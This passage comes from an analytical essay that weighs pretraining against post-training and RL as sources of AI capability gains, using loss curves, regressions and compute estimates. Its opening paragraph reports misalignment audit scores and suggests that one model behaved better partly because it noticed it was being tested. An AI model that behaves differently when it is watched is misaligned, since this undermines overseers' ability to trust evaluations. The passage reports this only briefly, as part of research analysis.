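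Kaplan also reports that pretraining may affect reliability. Anthropic put four models of different sizes through post-training at about the same time and rated their misaligned behaviour in automated audits, with lower scores being better. Haiku 5.5, the smallest, scored 3.19, Sonnet 5.5 scored 3.10, Opus 5.5 scored 2.79 and Fable 5.2 scored 2.67. Kaplan thinks stronger base models generalise better from training in good behaviour, but he calls the evidence preliminary. Fable 5.2 was also the most likely to notice that it was being tested, which may partly explain its better behaviour.

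### The fall in loss since early 2026

In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) concludes from the losses of OpenAI's models that the company's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training and the move to reasoning models, except for GPT-4.5. Over that period, OpenAI's best score on Epoch's index rose from 126 (GPT-4) to 152 (GPT-5.2). The loss then began to fall with GPT-5.3.

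To measure how sharp the change was, the evaluation organisation METR fitted two connected straight lines to OpenAI's losses, leaving out an unreleased model (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*). The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. A fall from 0.91 to 0.76 takes just under a year at the later rate and would have taken nearly seven years at the earlier one.

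METR's range for the speed-up is about 4 to 10 times, according to 机器之心, but capability scores have not sped up by nearly that much. On Anthropic's version of the index, OpenAI gained 22 points in the 11 months from GPT-4o to o3, while the loss was flat. It then gained 27 points in the 19 months from o3 to GPT-6.2 Astra, while the loss fell by 0.141. So a given drop in loss does not correspond to a fixed gain in capability. Post-training may have been adding less by 2026, with pretraining making up the difference, or the drop in loss may overstate how much the base models improved.

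One reason to suspect the second explanation is that the test text is all code. Developers have been putting more code into pretraining, so a model might get better at predicting code without improving as much at anything else. Toby Ord, who made the pessimistic estimate of RL's returns discussed earlier, has raised this objection and worries that the shape of OpenAI's curve might be an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this but considers it possible.

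OpenAI changed tokenisers between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and its published losses may not correct for that. If the new tokeniser splits the same code into 4% fewer tokens, a model exactly as good as GPT-4 would have a loss of 0.948 instead of 0.91, and GPT-4o's 0.904 would be a real improvement of almost 5%. The earlier, flat part of the curve would then understate progress, and some progress from pretraining would be attributed to post-training. This wouldn't affect the comparison of GPT-4o with o1 and o3, as long as all three share a tokeniser.

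The held-out set is also small, as OpenAI acknowledges. The 0.002 gap between o1 and o3 could easily be chance. A fall of 0.14 is much harder to attribute to chance, especially since every model predicts the same text, so an unusually easy or hard file affects them all. The small number of models is a bigger problem for METR's estimate. There are only 13, and the later slope depends on the few released since February 2026.

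Developers can also change the loss without changing how useful the final model is. Kaplan's examples are how the learning rate falls at the end of pretraining, additional training objectives, and the format of the test text, which could all make the loss look worse without affecting performance after RL. Raschka would like to see the same losses plotted against training compute instead of dates, which would help show whether they fell because of better methods or more spending.

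### Progress at a fixed loss

Comparing pairs of models only goes so far, because each pair differs in many ways. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, used 19 open-weight reasoning models instead, all those with a published base model and a score on Epoch's index, apart from one that was too large for the available machine. They have between 8 billion and 1 trillion parameters and came out between January 2025 and July 2026. Ivanov measured each base model's loss, adjusted it for differences between tokenisers, and fitted the formula

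score = a − b · loss + c · release date

The constant c, the gain per year between models with equal loss, was 6.9 points (95% confidence interval 4.8 to 9.0). The best open-weight reasoning models improved by 13.3 points a year over the same period, so c is 52% of their yearly improvement (interval 35% to 75%). The formula explains 90% of the variation in scores.

Ivanov also tested the objection about code by measuring losses on web text, code and a mixture of other material, all written after the models' training data ended. The three sets of losses correlated strongly, and using one set rather than another made little difference to the 52%. This only partly answers Ord's worry about OpenAI. The models range from 8 billion parameters to a trillion, and the biggest will predict almost everything better, so the losses would correlate even if newer models had an extra advantage on code. The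 sample also covers only a few months after OpenAI's losses began to fall faster.

The 52% share depends on the total used. Epoch's figure for the overall frontier, which includes closed models, is 16.6 points a year. The same 6.9 points would be only 42% of that. Restricting the analysis to a single developer's models could also change the result noticeably, though 52% always stayed within the margin of error. Ivanov isn't sure that the result applies to closed models.

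### Why 52% isn't RL's share

In Ivanov's formula, the effect of the release date includes every improvement over time that the base model's loss doesn't measure. RLVR is presumably a large part of this. Better SFT examples also contribute, as does distillation from stronger models, which open-weight developers use heavily. Newer models may also think for longer before they answer. Raschka adds the harness, the software around a model that lets it apply its knowledge, for instance by running code, although this matters more for agents than for exam-like benchmarks. Pretraining could contribute too, if developers have learned to choose data that teaches useful skills without lowering the average loss.

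Some of RL's effect could also be included in the half attributed to pretraining loss. Developers who pretrain well probably do RL well too, and the formula would attribute part of their skill at RL to their low losses. Better base models gain more from RL, as in the chess experiments, but the formula assumes that the two contributions add up.

When the contributions of pretraining and post-training multiply, there isn't a single correct way to divide the credit. Suppose a model solves a problem only if it has the necessary knowledge and manages to use it. Better pretraining raises the first probability from 40% to 80%, and better post-training raises the second from 50% to 100%, so the success rate goes from 20% to 80%. If we improve pretraining first, it adds 20 points and post-training adds 40. If we improve post-training first, it adds 20 points and pretraining adds 40. Each stage therefore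 accounts for one third or two thirds of the gain, depending on the order.

The 52% also describes a rate of improvement among models that all reason at length, not the share of a model's ability that comes from post-training. A model without pretraining would score close to zero no matter how much RL it received.

### When progress sped up

The timing of progress is further evidence that the later stages contribute to capability. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on its index began to rise 90% faster in April 2024. Growth in METR's time horizon, the length of task that models complete half the time, sped up by 40% in October 2024. Epoch notes that these accelerations roughly coincide with the arrival of reasoning models and a greater focus on RL. OpenAI's pretraining losses were almost flat at the time, so lower loss can't explain the acceleration,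 at least at that company.

OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1-preview, in September 2024, five months after Epoch's date. That date comes from a small number of record scores, so an error of a few months wouldn't be surprising. The October date for METR's measure fits the release better.

Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that separate straight lines for reasoning models and other models best described progress on three of four measures. Reasoning models had a one-off jump in performance and then improved about two to three times as fast as the others. Ivanov's sample contains only reasoning models, so the 52% leaves out that jump and may understate how much post-training and longer reasoning have added since 2024.

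### Where human feedback comes in

These results show very little about RLHF. Kaplan describes the RL stage as teaching models to solve science problems and write code, and also to be helpful, honest and harmless, so "RL" in Kaplan's argument covers both kinds of reward. The capability index is much better at detecting the effects of the first kind, because it is built from benchmarks, which mostly have right and wrong answers.

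RLHF barely changed GPT-4's average exam score, so it would hardly have raised the model's score on an index like this. Yet raters strongly preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3. GPT-4o had also been trained on human preferences, so o3's 22-point lead over it came on top of RLHF's contribution. The gains since 2024 are therefore mostly evidence about RLVR and longer reasoning, and aren't a reason to expect similar gains from collecting more human comparisons.

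### Where the compute goes

RL's share of training compute has grown greatly since InstructGPT, where SFT and RLHF together took less than 2% as much compute as pretraining. Nathan Lambert believes RL now takes more compute than pretraining on balance. In the chess study, the best share for RL was 20–28%.

RL's share of training compute depends heavily on how long each attempt is. As a rough rule, pretraining takes 6 operations per parameter for each token, while RL takes 8, of which 2 are for generating the token and 6 for training on it. Suppose a hypothetical model is pretrained on 20 trillion tokens and then trained with RL on 10⁸ attempts, roughly the number for Reflection AI's Beam. RL takes about 6% of the combined compute if attempts average 10,000 tokens, and 40% if they average 100,000, as they might for an agent working on a long task. RL's share of chip time would be higher because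 generating attempts is slow.

Anthropic has not published a breakdown of its training compute by stage, but Sam McCandlish, its chief architect, says that most Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ operations to train, and many took far less. Kaplan explains that better algorithms have driven most of the recent growth in ability, so a model's total training compute is now a much worse guide to its ability than its pretraining loss is. Anthropic still needs a great deal of compute for experiments, synthetic data and RL.

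An exact breakdown of compute by stage wouldn't show how much ability each stage added. In the Qwen3 results, for example, distillation from a stronger model used a tenth of the GPU-hours that RL did and gave a higher maths score.
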